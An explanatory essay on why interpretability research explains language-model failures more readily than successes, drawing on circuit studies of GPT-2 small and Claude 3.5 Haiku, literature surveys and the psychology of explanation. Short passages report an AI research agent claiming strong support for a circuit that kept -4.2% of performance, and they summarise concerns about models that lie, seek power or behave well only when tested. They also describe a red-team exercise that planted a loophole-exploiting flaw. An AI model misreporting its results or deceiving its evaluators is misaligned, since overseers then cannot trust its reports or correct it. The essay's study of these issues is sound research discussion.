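# Why interpretability work explains model failures more readily than successes

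## What does it mean to explain a model's failure or its success?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. Training automatically adjusts a network's millions or billions of numerical parameters until its outputs fit the data, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the finished network computes with them. People in and around the field often say that researchers can quite often explain why a model invented a fact, or why a doctored input fooled it, but struggle to explain why the same model got an ordinary question right. This may be a real asymmetry in what the methods can do, but it may also arise, at least partly, because researchers ask a narrower question about failures than about successes.

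Here, a failure is an output that is wrong by a stated standard, such as an answer key, and a success is one that is right by the same standard. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines one of each in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that Karpathy did not write. The same parameters produced both answers. Most readers will want only the wrong one explained, but saying that the model "knows who Michael Jordan is" doesn't describe the mechanism that produced the right one.

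### From text to next-token scores

Claude 3.5 Haiku, like the other language models discussed below, is a transformer. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "Mary" is 3.56 higher than the logit for "John", then "Mary" is *e*^3.56, or about 35, times as probable.

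Between the tokens and the logits lies a stack of layers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer then adds two terms to it:

*new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output*

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to produce logits. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations, which change with every input, whereas the parameters are fixed after training.

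The feed-forward part works within one position at a time, while attention moves information between positions through separate units called attention heads. A head compares a "query" from the receiving position with a "key" from each position that might supply information. The better the match, the more the head copies from that position, or "attends" to it. Since every head adds its output to the same running vector, an experimenter can examine what one head contributed, or remove its contribution and observe the effect.

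### Experiments on one sentence

In the best-known use of these experiments, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs one narrow task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and counted an output as right if the correct name had a higher logit than the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small passed 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. This standard is lenient, though, and the average probability of the correct name was only 49%.

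The crudest way to find out which heads do this is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Setting a head's output to zero is easy, but later parts of the network may rely on that output having its usual average value, so a zero can break more than the experimenter meant to test. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, so they instead replaced each output with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three different names and no repeat. This average keeps what those sentences share, such as the presence of a name in a given position, and loses what the task depends on, such as which name it is and whether it has occurred before. If the logit difference falls after the replacement, the head was supplying something needed for the task.

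Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity from a particular second run. The experimenter runs the model on the Mary-and-John sentence, runs it again on a sentence with three unrelated names, and then repeats the first run with one head's activity copied from the second. The experimenter can also patch in the opposite direction, from the original run into the altered one. Rai and colleagues explain that the first procedure finds components that an output needs, while the reverse finds components that partly restore it on their own. Wang and colleagues refined the method into path patching, which sends the copied activity only along chosen connections. This separates a head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through other heads.

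The explanation depends on what one measures. Rai and colleagues recommend the logit difference, because it cancels out the effect of a component that raises "Mary" and "John" equally. The experiment therefore explains why the model chose "Mary" rather than "John", the named alternative or foil, but it reveals little about why the model chose a name at all.

Attribution divides the output score among the parts that produced it, without changing the run. Because the final vector is a sum, one can take the piece that a single head added and calculate how far it points towards "Mary". The answer is approximate, since a normalization step rescales the vector just before the logits. For the heads that write names to the output, Wang and colleagues found that the more a head attended to a name, the more it increased that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). In larger models, where patching components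 one by one takes too long, researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every patch from two forward passes and one backward pass. An attribution score does not show what the model would do without the component, because other components may compensate.

Heads and neurons are convenient units for experiments, but the information in a model may not divide neatly among them. Single neurons typically respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features, patterns of activity that they can link to a recognizable concept or role. In the IOI study, for example, some heads steer later heads away from "John", and their signal could carry either the name itself or the position where it first appeared in the sentence. Wang and colleagues patched in activity from sentences that differed in one or the other. Changing the position reduced the logit difference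 by at least 88% as much as patching the heads themselves did. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect. These activations therefore carry the position of the repeated name, and the model uses it.

Wang and colleagues had to guess at that feature and design a test for it. More recent methods learn many features at once. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, built from 30 million features, few of which are active at any one time. They labelled the important ones by looking at texts that activated them, then drew attribution graphs, which show how active features influence one another on a given prompt. The substitute does not match the original exactly, so the graphs include the discrepancy as "error nodes", which Lindsey and colleagues cannot interpret. They check the main conclusions they draw from the graphs by intervening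 on the real model.

### The circuit for "Mary"

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of some behaviour. Wang and colleagues worked back from the logits to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups.

At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and record its position. *Induction heads* do much the same less directly, using information that *previous token heads* copy from each token to the position after it. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) then bring this record to the end of the sentence, where they change the queries of three *name mover heads* so that those heads attend less to either "John". The name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to. A separate check of their parameters found that a name given to these heads would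 be among their top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Together, the heads list the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

Two groups of heads fit this procedure less well. *Negative name mover heads* make the name they attend to a less likely output, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate that this helps the model hedge its predictions. They found the *backup name mover heads* by accident. When they ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying. Anyone relying on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

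Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely a proposed explanation matches what the model does. With every head outside the circuit ablated, the average logit difference was about 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which they report as 87% of the performance. They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and compared the results. The two stayed similar for most selections of heads, but a deliberate search found sets whose removal made their logit differences diverge by up to 3.09, nearly the whole of the original effect. The circuit is therefore missing some of what the model can use for this task. It also doesn't explain the feed-forward layers, which the team left running, though the model cannot do the task if all of those after the first layer are ablated.

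In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The 87% measures behavioural faithfulness, while the evidence for the steps comes from the patching experiments and the checks of individual heads.

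The IOI circuit was found in 2022, in a model that was small even then, but it is still used as a test case. The paper for *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, calls IOI the most-replicated task in the literature on circuit discovery and uses the 2022 heads as the reference for checking six automatic methods. The circuit reproduces the model's mistakes much less reliably than its right answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that it reproduced only 15.2% of the mistakes under the same kind of ablation.

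### Four different things to explain

A request to explain a failure or a success can be a request for any of four things.

An explanation may concern *one wrong output*, such as the Karpathy answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced it to features they labelled "can't answer". These are active by default when a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku something, and they push it towards an apology. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Karpathy's name activated some of those familiarity features, so the model did not apologise, even though it evidently could not correctly name a paper of his. When the team inhibited the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

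Explaining a success may mean explaining *one right output*. In the matched pair, the explanation for the right answer is largely the same as for the wrong one. Jordan's name activated the familiarity features more strongly, they suppressed "can't answer", and the model answered. In both cases, Lindsey and colleagues traced why the model gave an answer at all, but not why it gave that particular answer. They don't explain why it said "Basketball", and about its choice of paper they say only that a famous deep-learning paper is a plausible guess for a deep-learning researcher. Even the part they traced is probably incomplete for both answers, because they warn that their interventions had to be much stronger than the activity they were imitating.

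The request may also concern *a recurring kind of error*. If the model rules out repeated names, as the IOI circuit suggests, then repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short remark about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part in which John hands something over, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues had used an account of how the model succeeds to predict where it fails. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads do something on them that their analysis does not cover.

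Two other studies identify classes of recurring errors and something the errors in each class share, but not the circuits or heads responsible. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested language models on the capitals of places where the most populous city is not the capital, such as Illinois, whose capital is Springfield rather than Chicago. On average, GPT-2 preferred the wrong city at every layer, whereas it preferred the right one throughout for places like France, where the most populous city is the capital. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studies models that answer factual questions from memory. Supplying the first token of the correct answer fixed between a fifth and a half of their errors on longer answers in English, which suggests that the models had much of the knowledge but began their answers wrongly.

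The broadest thing to explain is *a competence*, the ability to give right outputs across a whole range of inputs. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models. They point out that a good score may come from memorized patterns, and that an occasional mistake does not prove that the ability is absent. The IOI circuit explains a competence of sorts, but a tiny one, limited to 15 templates and two names, and the explanation no longer holds for sentences that repeat both names.

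The failure in the Karpathy answer looks easier to explain than how Claude 3.5 Haiku recalls facts about people, because the failure is a single output. An explanation of one output has to be true of only one input, and it can leave out every component that made no difference. An explanation of a competence has to hold for inputs nobody has tried yet, and it has to include components like the backup name movers, which do little on an ordinary run but a great deal when other heads are disabled. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) places these two kinds of explanation in separate threads of research. One thread addresses the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" The other, which the paper identifies with mechanistic interpretability, addresses "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" Neither question mentions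 success or failure, but people tend to ask the particular question about errors and the general one about skills, and so they mistake a difference in scope for a difference between failing and succeeding.

A fairer test would compare one wrong output with one right output, or a class of errors with right answers to a comparably wide class of prompts. Some asymmetry may well remain. A single right answer can be as hard to trace as a single wrong one without anybody noticing, since few people ask how a right answer was produced. There is also some merit in the reply that the general question is the one worth asking about successes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that interpretability aims to explain how networks generalize. If that is the aim, explanations of success will lag for a reason that has little to do with how hard it is to trace a right answer.

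### Mechanism and training history

Two explanations can also be compatible because one describes the mechanism, meaning the steps that lead from a particular input to its output inside the finished model, while the other describes how the training data and objective produced that mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues give both kinds of explanation for invented facts. The suppression of "can't answer" features is part of the mechanism. The training explanation is that a language model first learns to predict the next stretch of text, which rewards a plausible guess even about an obscure name, and that later training to decline such questions only partly succeeds.

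Explanations based on training cover successes as naturally as failures. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a model that learned capitals only from lines of the form "The capital of X is", followed by the answer, and then had to complete sixteen other wordings. It gave the exact answer 99.2% of the time after "So the capital of X is", 3.9% of the time after "X's capital is", and never after "- Capital of X:". Accuracy depended most on how many of the training line's last words came directly before the answer. The wording also mattered, since "The capital in X is" reached 89.1% and "The chief city in X is" only 8.5% with the same amount of overlap. The same fact about the training data thus accounts for both right and wrong answers, without reference to attention heads.

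Saying that a model succeeds because training rewarded right answers leaves open how it produces them. Millière and Buckner raise this objection to explanations that cite the learning objective or redescribe the model as a next-token predictor. Conversely, knowing how a model works may not explain why it works that way. Wang and colleagues showed that backup heads take over when the name movers are gone, but not why GPT-2 small has backup heads. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so favours networks that can do without any one of them. They did not test this guess, and knowing which heads take over does not show whether it is right.

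## Are failures studied more than successes, and who has reason to study them?

Researchers may have explained more failures than successes simply because they have examined more failures. The available counts only partly support this. In language model research in general, papers constantly mention faults, and a growing share discuss them at some length. But researchers who trace mechanisms inside models have mostly chosen to study things the models do correctly.

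### How many papers are about limitations

The broadest count comes from Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, short for "limitations of large language models". They collected 245,835 papers from January 2022 to March 2025, most of them preprints, and kept the 64,110 whose title or abstract contained at least one of 90 keywords linked to language models. They had a language model, Llama-3.1-70b-Instruct, rate each abstract from 0 to 5 for how much it discussed the limitations of large language models. They counted the 14,648 papers that scored 3 or more as limitations research. By the first quarter of 2025, such papers made up over 30% of all papers on language models.

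To check the model's ratings, the team had people rate 445 of the papers on the same scale. Agreement between the model and the human raters was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among the human raters was 0.75, so the model did about as well as another person would have. When it made mistakes, it tended to overstate how much a paper discussed limitations.

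The threshold is also low. A paper scores 3 if it discusses one or two limitations in moderate detail without making them its main subject, and half of the 14,648 papers scored exactly 3. Only 559 scored 5, the score for papers entirely about limitations. Another 24,721 papers scored 2 because they mention a limitation briefly, for instance to justify a new method. If these are included, about three-quarters of the papers that deal with language models mention some flaw in the title or abstract.

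Kostikova and colleagues counted papers on limitations, whether or not they were interpretability papers. A paper that measures how often a model invents references would qualify even if it didn't explain why. "Limitation" is also a broader term than "failure", since the survey's topics include computing costs and privacy risks, which are not wrong answers. There is no matching count of papers on what language models do well, and the other 70% are not papers about successes. The survey can therefore show that interest in faults is large and rising, but not that it exceeds interest in correct performance.

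### What circuit researchers chose to explain

No published count seems to sort interpretability papers by whether the output they explain was right or wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews the field using a formal protocol and records model type, technique, code availability and the size of the models tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into six orientations by their goals, assumptions and trade-offs. One, for example, aims at practical safety interventions, and another at complete understanding of the mechanism. Neither survey separates explanations of errors from explanations of right answers.

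A small count is possible, though. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) assembles 30 interpretability projects to test an AI system that checks research by rerunning its code. Ten of the projects replicate well-established results, which the team chose because earlier researchers had already documented the circuits. These ten can be classified by what each explains.

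| Task | What the model has to do | What the study explains |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Complete a sentence with the name that has occurred only once | Right outputs |
| Acronyms | Turn "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO" | Right outputs |
| Greater-than | Give a war that began in 1732 a later closing year | Right outputs |
| Docstrings | Name a function's arguments in its documentation | Right outputs |
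| Induction | Having seen A followed by B, predict B after the next A | Right outputs |
| Modular addition | Add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number | Right outputs |
| Balanced brackets | Judge whether every bracket in a sequence has a partner | Right outputs |
| Maximum of a list | Pick the largest number | Right outputs |
| Gendered pronouns | Choose a pronoun using information about gender | Right outputs by the task's own standard |
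| Copy suppression | Make words that have already occurred less likely | What certain attention heads do |

Eight of the ten studies plainly explain successes. The pronoun study does too if we judge by its answer key, but the example Bai and colleagues give treats "she" as the right pronoun for a nurse, which many people would call a stereotype. The copy suppression study examines a component that discourages repetition, rather than a task. None of the ten sets out to explain a wrong answer. The models are also small. Several of the studies use GPT-2, and the docstring study uses a four-layer transformer with no feed-forward layers.

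The remaining twenty projects are more varied, but few of them concern failures. Ten are published research with public code, on subjects such as how models recall facts, track what the characters in a story believe, or play chess. One of these looks for internal signs of hallucination when a model answers financial questions from retrieved documents. Another removes chosen concepts from a model, to control its behaviour rather than to explain an error. The last ten are open questions that the team set for AI research agents, mostly about how a model represents or recognizes things such as sarcasm, misspellings or unanswerable questions. One is why models struggle to produce exactly the number of items requested. Another is why a model given different personas ends up with the same preferences each time, which may or may not be a fault. In total, two or three of the thirty projects are about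 failure.

The thirty projects show which results researchers treat as standard, and these are about small models getting things right. But the projects were picked to test a piece of software, so they are not a fair sample of the field. The ten replications are the least representative, because a project needed a known circuit to be included.

The 2026 reviews suggest that newer work has changed more in its purpose than in its examples. Barez and colleagues report that AI safety motivates many studies, and the uses they review, such as erasing dangerous knowledge, steering a model away from some behaviour or monitoring it for deception, all respond to something going wrong. Yet their recurring case study in the chapters on features, circuits and training is the induction head, a mechanism for continuing a pattern correctly. Sawant and Krejčí also make it their central example of circuit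 analysis. A researcher can study how a model works in order to prevent failures later, but Barez and colleagues point out that although many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, this link is largely untested.

### Who needs an explanation of a failure

The most direct demand for explanations of failures comes from people who have to make a model work. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists five audiences for interpretability and what each needs. Engineers who deploy a model in a product need explanations of its errors because they have to debug it.

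Orgad and colleagues also give a reason why developers should care more about failures. Many abilities improve predictably as models get larger, so a developer can get more right answers by spending more on training, without understanding how the model produces them. Hallucination, bias and vulnerability to doctored inputs have persisted as models have grown, and in some cases have got worse. Ordinary testing reveals these faults but not their causes. If a larger model will not remove a fault, understanding its mechanism might suggest a fix or rule out some candidates. On this argument, explanations are most valuable where scale has failed, whether or not they are easier to find there.

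An engineer may want a failure fixed without wanting it explained, and has little reason to study the mechanism behind an error that changing the prompt can get rid of. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that a recent benchmark found that rewording the prompt or training the model further often steers its behaviour better than interpretability methods do. They also concede that, for many lines of interpretability research, there is no decisive evidence yet that the methods beat such alternatives.

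Safety is a second reason to study failures, and AI companies have funded this work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compares the eventual tool to a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, along with weaknesses that users could exploit. He argues that behaviour alone is poor evidence of such problems, because a deceptive model might behave well when tested and people can currently discover ways of tricking a model only by trying them. Anthropic also plans to use interpretability commercially in industries that will pay for explanations of decisions, so the essay partly describes its business plans.

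Amodei describes one trial of the approach. A "red team" at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to find the flaw. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. His wording implies that others succeeded without them, and he doesn't say how much the tools helped. Because the flaw was planted, the teams had a definite answer to find, which may not be true for someone investigating a natural fault.

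In the second case, Anthropic analysed the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 as part of a safety audit before the model's release. Orgad and colleagues cite this as an example of interpretability work that had a precise practical use and evidence that it helped. Such an audit starts from a suspicion about what the model might do. Even if it finds no failure to explain, it directs the laboratory's attention to misbehaviour rather than to the millions of ordinary answers the model gets right.

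Outsiders have less opportunity to do the same, because most interpretability methods need a model's parameters and activations, which companies usually keep private for their most capable systems. The organizations with the strongest commercial reason to investigate a failure in such a model are therefore often the only ones able to look inside it. An academic who wants to trace a mechanism has to use a model with public parameters, even if the failures users complain about are in other models.

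### Who needs an explanation of a success

Some users of interpretability work need explanations of successes as well as failures. Of the five audiences that Orgad and colleagues list, only deployment engineers need explanations of errors specifically. In one of their examples, a radiologist needs to know whether an AI diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. This matters just as much when the diagnosis is right, because a model that relied on the wrong evidence may misdiagnose the next patient. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions, whether or not they are mistaken.

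People also want to learn from models that outperform them. Orgad and colleagues cite researchers who extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to grandmasters. Model designers, too, want to understand what works so they can copy it. According to the same paper, work on induction heads showed what an older family of architectures lacked and directly influenced the design of a newer one, Mamba.

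Safety may eventually require explaining how models succeed, as well as how they fail. Explanations of past failures cannot assure a regulator that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because such a mechanism may not have caused a failure yet. Orgad and colleagues call this kind of verification largely unsolved, even for models whose parameters are public.

### Why papers dwell on flaws

Academic habits, along with customers and safety teams, help explain why three-quarters of abstracts mention a flaw. Bowman (2022), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) often play down what their systems can do, frequently in reaction to hype, and so make false or misleading claims about the systems' limits.

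One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study in which researchers automatically added material to reading-comprehension tests in a way that fooled models but not people. The best system they examined scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 and 69. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

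The delay between a model's release and its analysis makes this worse. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None of them examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and the median gap between release and analysis was nearly three years. A reader of such papers compares the successes of the newest systems with the weaknesses of old ones, and researchers can end up explaining failures that the latest models no longer produce. On one test of commonsense reasoning, the much-analysed BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model with a nearly identical interface, reached 96%.

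Some test sets also contain only failures. Researchers build them by asking people to write examples until they find ones that a particular model gets wrong. As Bowman points out, researchers can build such a set against any model that makes errors, and the model will score zero on it. That score does not measure how often the model fails in general. The set may still be useful to someone who wants errors to analyse, and errors are much easier to find in it than in ordinary use.

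Bowman's explanation of the motive is open to question. If researchers were mainly trying to restrain hype, it would be strange for so many of them to describe a flaw and then announce a method that fixes it. A simpler explanation is that they describe the flaw to promote the fix, since a new system seems to contribute more when existing ones look worse. Writers in fields that nobody hypes have the same reason to disparage earlier work. One of Bowman's own cases fits this explanation better than it fits modesty. A 2021 paper cited an argument that models cannot learn meaning from text alone, then used it to motivate a new training technique that still relied on text alone. Kostikova and colleagues also found 24,721 papers that mention a limitation only briefly, which is at least consistent with this motive, although their survey did not record why each author included the limitation.

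None of this makes failures better understood. An author who uses a flaw to motivate a new method has to show that the flaw exists and that the method reduces it. If the scores improve, few reviewers will insist on knowing which attention heads caused the flaw.

### Why circuit studies start from clean tasks

Researchers who look for circuits have nearly the opposite incentive. Ablation and patching work best on a strong, consistent behaviour, such as GPT-2 small almost always choosing "Mary". The model got only about 700 of Wang and colleagues' 100,000 sentences wrong, and those errors may not share a cause. A researcher who wants a diagram with named parts would naturally start with the sentences the model got right.

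Known circuits attract further work. People who invent a new method for finding circuits need an example with an accepted answer to test it on, which is why the circuit for "Mary" is still in use. Bowman notes that analysts in NLP more generally also have a reason to stay with older models, because they can be sure of reproducing known effects. GPT-2, for example, is now seven years old.

Publication standards do little to push researchers elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues complain that reviewers accept interpretability papers for novel methods without asking for an application, and may dismiss practical demonstrations as mere engineering. They add that much of the research uses simplified tasks and small models, and that many studies of language models examine the prediction of a single token, although people use these models to produce whole passages. They still consider such settings valuable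 as controlled tests, but warn that the findings may not carry over to realistic ones.

A known answer can also distort the research that relies on it. When Bai and colleagues had an AI agent replicate the study of indirect object identification, the circuit it found kept -4.2% of the model's performance, so on average it favoured the wrong name. The agent still reported that the results strongly supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had memorized the published findings. Agents were no more careful on the open questions, which had no known answer. One proposed a circuit for recognizing unanswerable questions even though removing that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing components at random. Both examples come from automated research and may have little bearing on human researchers. Still, a well-known solution does not guarantee a sound explanation, even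 for a success as thoroughly studied as "Mary".

### An older argument about studying what goes right

Industrial safety researchers have had a similar dispute about accidents. Erik Hollnagel argued in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014) that his field had concentrated too much on things going wrong. If an operation fails once in 10,000 attempts, investigators study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. Hollnagel thinks this is a mistake because failures and successes usually both come from people adjusting their work to the conditions they face. He calls the study of failures Safety-I and proposes adding Safety-II, the study of how everyday work succeeds.

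Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, replied in *Safety III* (2020) that Hollnagel had caricatured the older approach. Safety engineers investigate accidents, but they also analyse hazards in advance and design systems to control them, which already requires them to know how the system is supposed to work. She considers the choice between studying failures and studying successes a false one.

Hollnagel's central point suits neural networks well. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were involved in both its right answer about Michael Jordan and its wrong one about Andrej Karpathy, so anyone studying only the error would have missed their role in the right answer. His complaint that successes are neglected, however, fits the literature on limitations far better than circuit research, where investigators have studied right answers and mostly left wrong ones alone. Leveson's objection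 also applies, because an auditor who wants to rule out a dangerous mechanism is doing something close to hazard analysis and has to understand how the model normally works before there is a failure to investigate.

### Which questions get asked

Incentives can explain much of this pattern. Companies ask about misbehaviour because it costs them money and may endanger people, researchers who propose new methods mention flaws because they are offering remedies, and circuit researchers choose tasks that models already perform well because their tools need a steady signal. These incentives help explain which questions people ask, but they are not evidence that those questions are easy to answer.

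Demand for explanations of failures is high, yet researchers have explained few of the errors that models make on realistic benchmarks. Circuit researchers have been free to pick the easiest successes they could find, and even those explanations have gaps. To tell which kind of output is easier to explain, we would need to know how many attempts at each had failed, but researchers seldom publish failed attempts. If researchers had explained a hundred errors and ten successes, errors might be easier to explain, or ten times as many people might have tried to explain them.

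Over time, incentives could also affect how hard failures are to explain. If laboratories keep paying for ways to diagnose misbehaviour, they will build better tools and larger collections of examples for that purpose, which may make failures easier to explain. That advantage would come from the investment, so similar spending on right answers might make successes easier to explain too.

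## Why does a wrong answer call for explanation, and how does a contrast help?

Weiner (1979) cited evidence that people are more likely to ask "why" after a failure than after a success, and thought it plausible that unexpected events would also prompt the question. *"Spontaneous" Causal Thinking* (Weiner, 1985) reviewed studies that had recorded people's thoughts during or after a task, or analysed what they had written. It listed unexpected events and unmet goals among the things that lead people to look for causes without being asked.

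Failures are often unexpected, so it is easy to confuse failure and unexpectedness as triggers of causal thinking. Kanazawa (1992), in *Outcome or Expectancy?*, varied them separately. In the first experiment, with 44 participants, only expectancy independently affected spontaneous causal thinking. In the second, with 100 participants, the outcome mattered only when the search for causes was not spontaneous. Kanazawa took this as a strong sign that earlier studies had found an effect of failure because they had prompted people to explain.

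If Kanazawa is right, people ask about a language model's error mainly because they expected a right answer, and what they expect depends on the model. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 tends to favour the largest city over the actual capital in places like Illinois, so someone who knew this would be more surprised by the answer "Springfield" than by "Chicago". The second experiment seems to fit people who investigate errors for a living. An engineer who has to account for a bad outcome will look for its cause even if she expected it.

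### Abnormal events and abnormal causes

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, define an abnormal event as one with "highly available alternatives", meaning that people can easily remember or imagine something else happening instead. On their theory, people need not have predicted anything, because the event itself brings the alternatives to mind. People then judge how normal the event was by comparing it with those alternatives.

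When a question has an answer key, a wrong answer is abnormal in this sense almost by definition. If a model answers "Lyon" and the key has "Paris", the reader already sees the alternative. Readers seldom think of an alternative when the answer is correct.

Abnormality also affects which causes people accept as an explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research in philosophy and psychology, describes Hilton and Slugoski's 1986 argument that people pick out the unusual conditions and leave the rest in the background. Asked why the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, people prefer "because of faulty seals" to "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere". The explosion needed both, but only the faulty seals were unusual, since there is oxygen at every launch.

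The norm can also concern what should happen, not just what usually happens. Miller also describes an experiment about a man whose own choices, such as visiting his parents or stopping for a burger, had delayed him on his way home. Participants were more likely to name a choice as the cause if they considered it inappropriate. An answer key sets a norm for what a model should answer, which is why people can ask for an explanation of a model's wrong answer even if the model is usually wrong.

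People may also accept a simpler explanation when something has failed. In a study by Leddo and colleagues that Miller reports, participants rated explanations of why Fred went to a restaurant. They rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" above either reason alone, but for failed actions they preferred a single reason. The study concerned people rather than neural networks, but the preference makes some sense. Fred needs both hunger and money to go to the restaurant, whereas lacking either is enough to keep him out. Someone who finds one missing condition may therefore feel they have explained a failure, while finding one condition that was present would hardly seem to explain a success.

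Successes can become puzzling once we see what they involve. Peter Lipton's *What Good Is an Explanation?* (2001) gives the example of the moon, which always turns the same side towards the earth. To do this, it has to spin exactly once per orbit, which is a surprising coincidence until one knows the cause. Most people never wonder about it, perhaps because they assume that the moon doesn't spin. Right answers from a language model are similar. "Mary" is the obvious name to anyone who can read English, but it is much less obvious that a few dozen rounds of multiplication and addition on lists of numbers would produce it.

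### How an error supplies its own foil

Germund Hesslow, whose 1988 account Miller quotes, argued that we always explain a difference, namely why an object has a property that the members of some reference class lack. The choice of reference class determines which causes are relevant. Lipton and Miller use the term "foil" for the alternative that did not happen, or for the case in which the event being explained did not happen.

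When a model gives a wrong answer, the answer key makes the foil obvious. "Why did the model say 'Lyon'?" can only sensibly mean "Why 'Lyon' rather than 'Paris'?" When the model correctly says "Paris", there is no default foil. The foil might be another French city, another capital, a word that isn't a city, or an apology for not knowing. Miller makes the same point about everyday questions. "Because she was hot" is a good explanation of why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a bad one of why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain both.

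When a model is usually right, it is also easier to find a comparison for an error than for a success. GPT-2 small got about 700 of Wang and colleagues' 100,000 two-name sentences wrong. An investigator can probably match each of those errors with many right answers to very similar sentences, and look for what was different. Someone who wants to match a right answer with an error has only about 700 to choose from, and may find none that is similar enough. This makes failures easier to explain, although researchers can reduce the advantage by making their own comparison cases, for example by altering a prompt until the model gets it wrong. The advantage would be reversed for a model that was usually wrong.

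### Lipton's difference condition

In a series of papers beginning with *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Lipton worked out how a foil narrows an explanation. Under his difference condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than the foil, Q, must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen.

His standard example, which he also uses in *Making a Difference* (1993), concerns paresis, a partial paralysis that can result from untreated syphilis. Smith has paresis and Jones does not. If Smith had syphilis and Jones never did, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones became paralysed, but it does not explain why Smith rather than Doe became paralysed if Doe had syphilis too. The infection explains the contrast with Jones even though no doctor could have predicted Smith's illness from it, since most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis.

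A complete explanation of Smith's paresis would have to list causes that together guaranteed it, and nobody can do that. Explaining why Smith rather than Jones has paresis is easier, because the contrast holds fixed whatever the two men have in common, and the investigator doesn't need to know everything they share. Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap". He also thinks a foil makes the question clearer. The runner Johnson could have failed to win a race in countless ways, and each would require something different to have happened earlier. If we ask why Johnson won rather than Christie, we need to consider only one of those ways.

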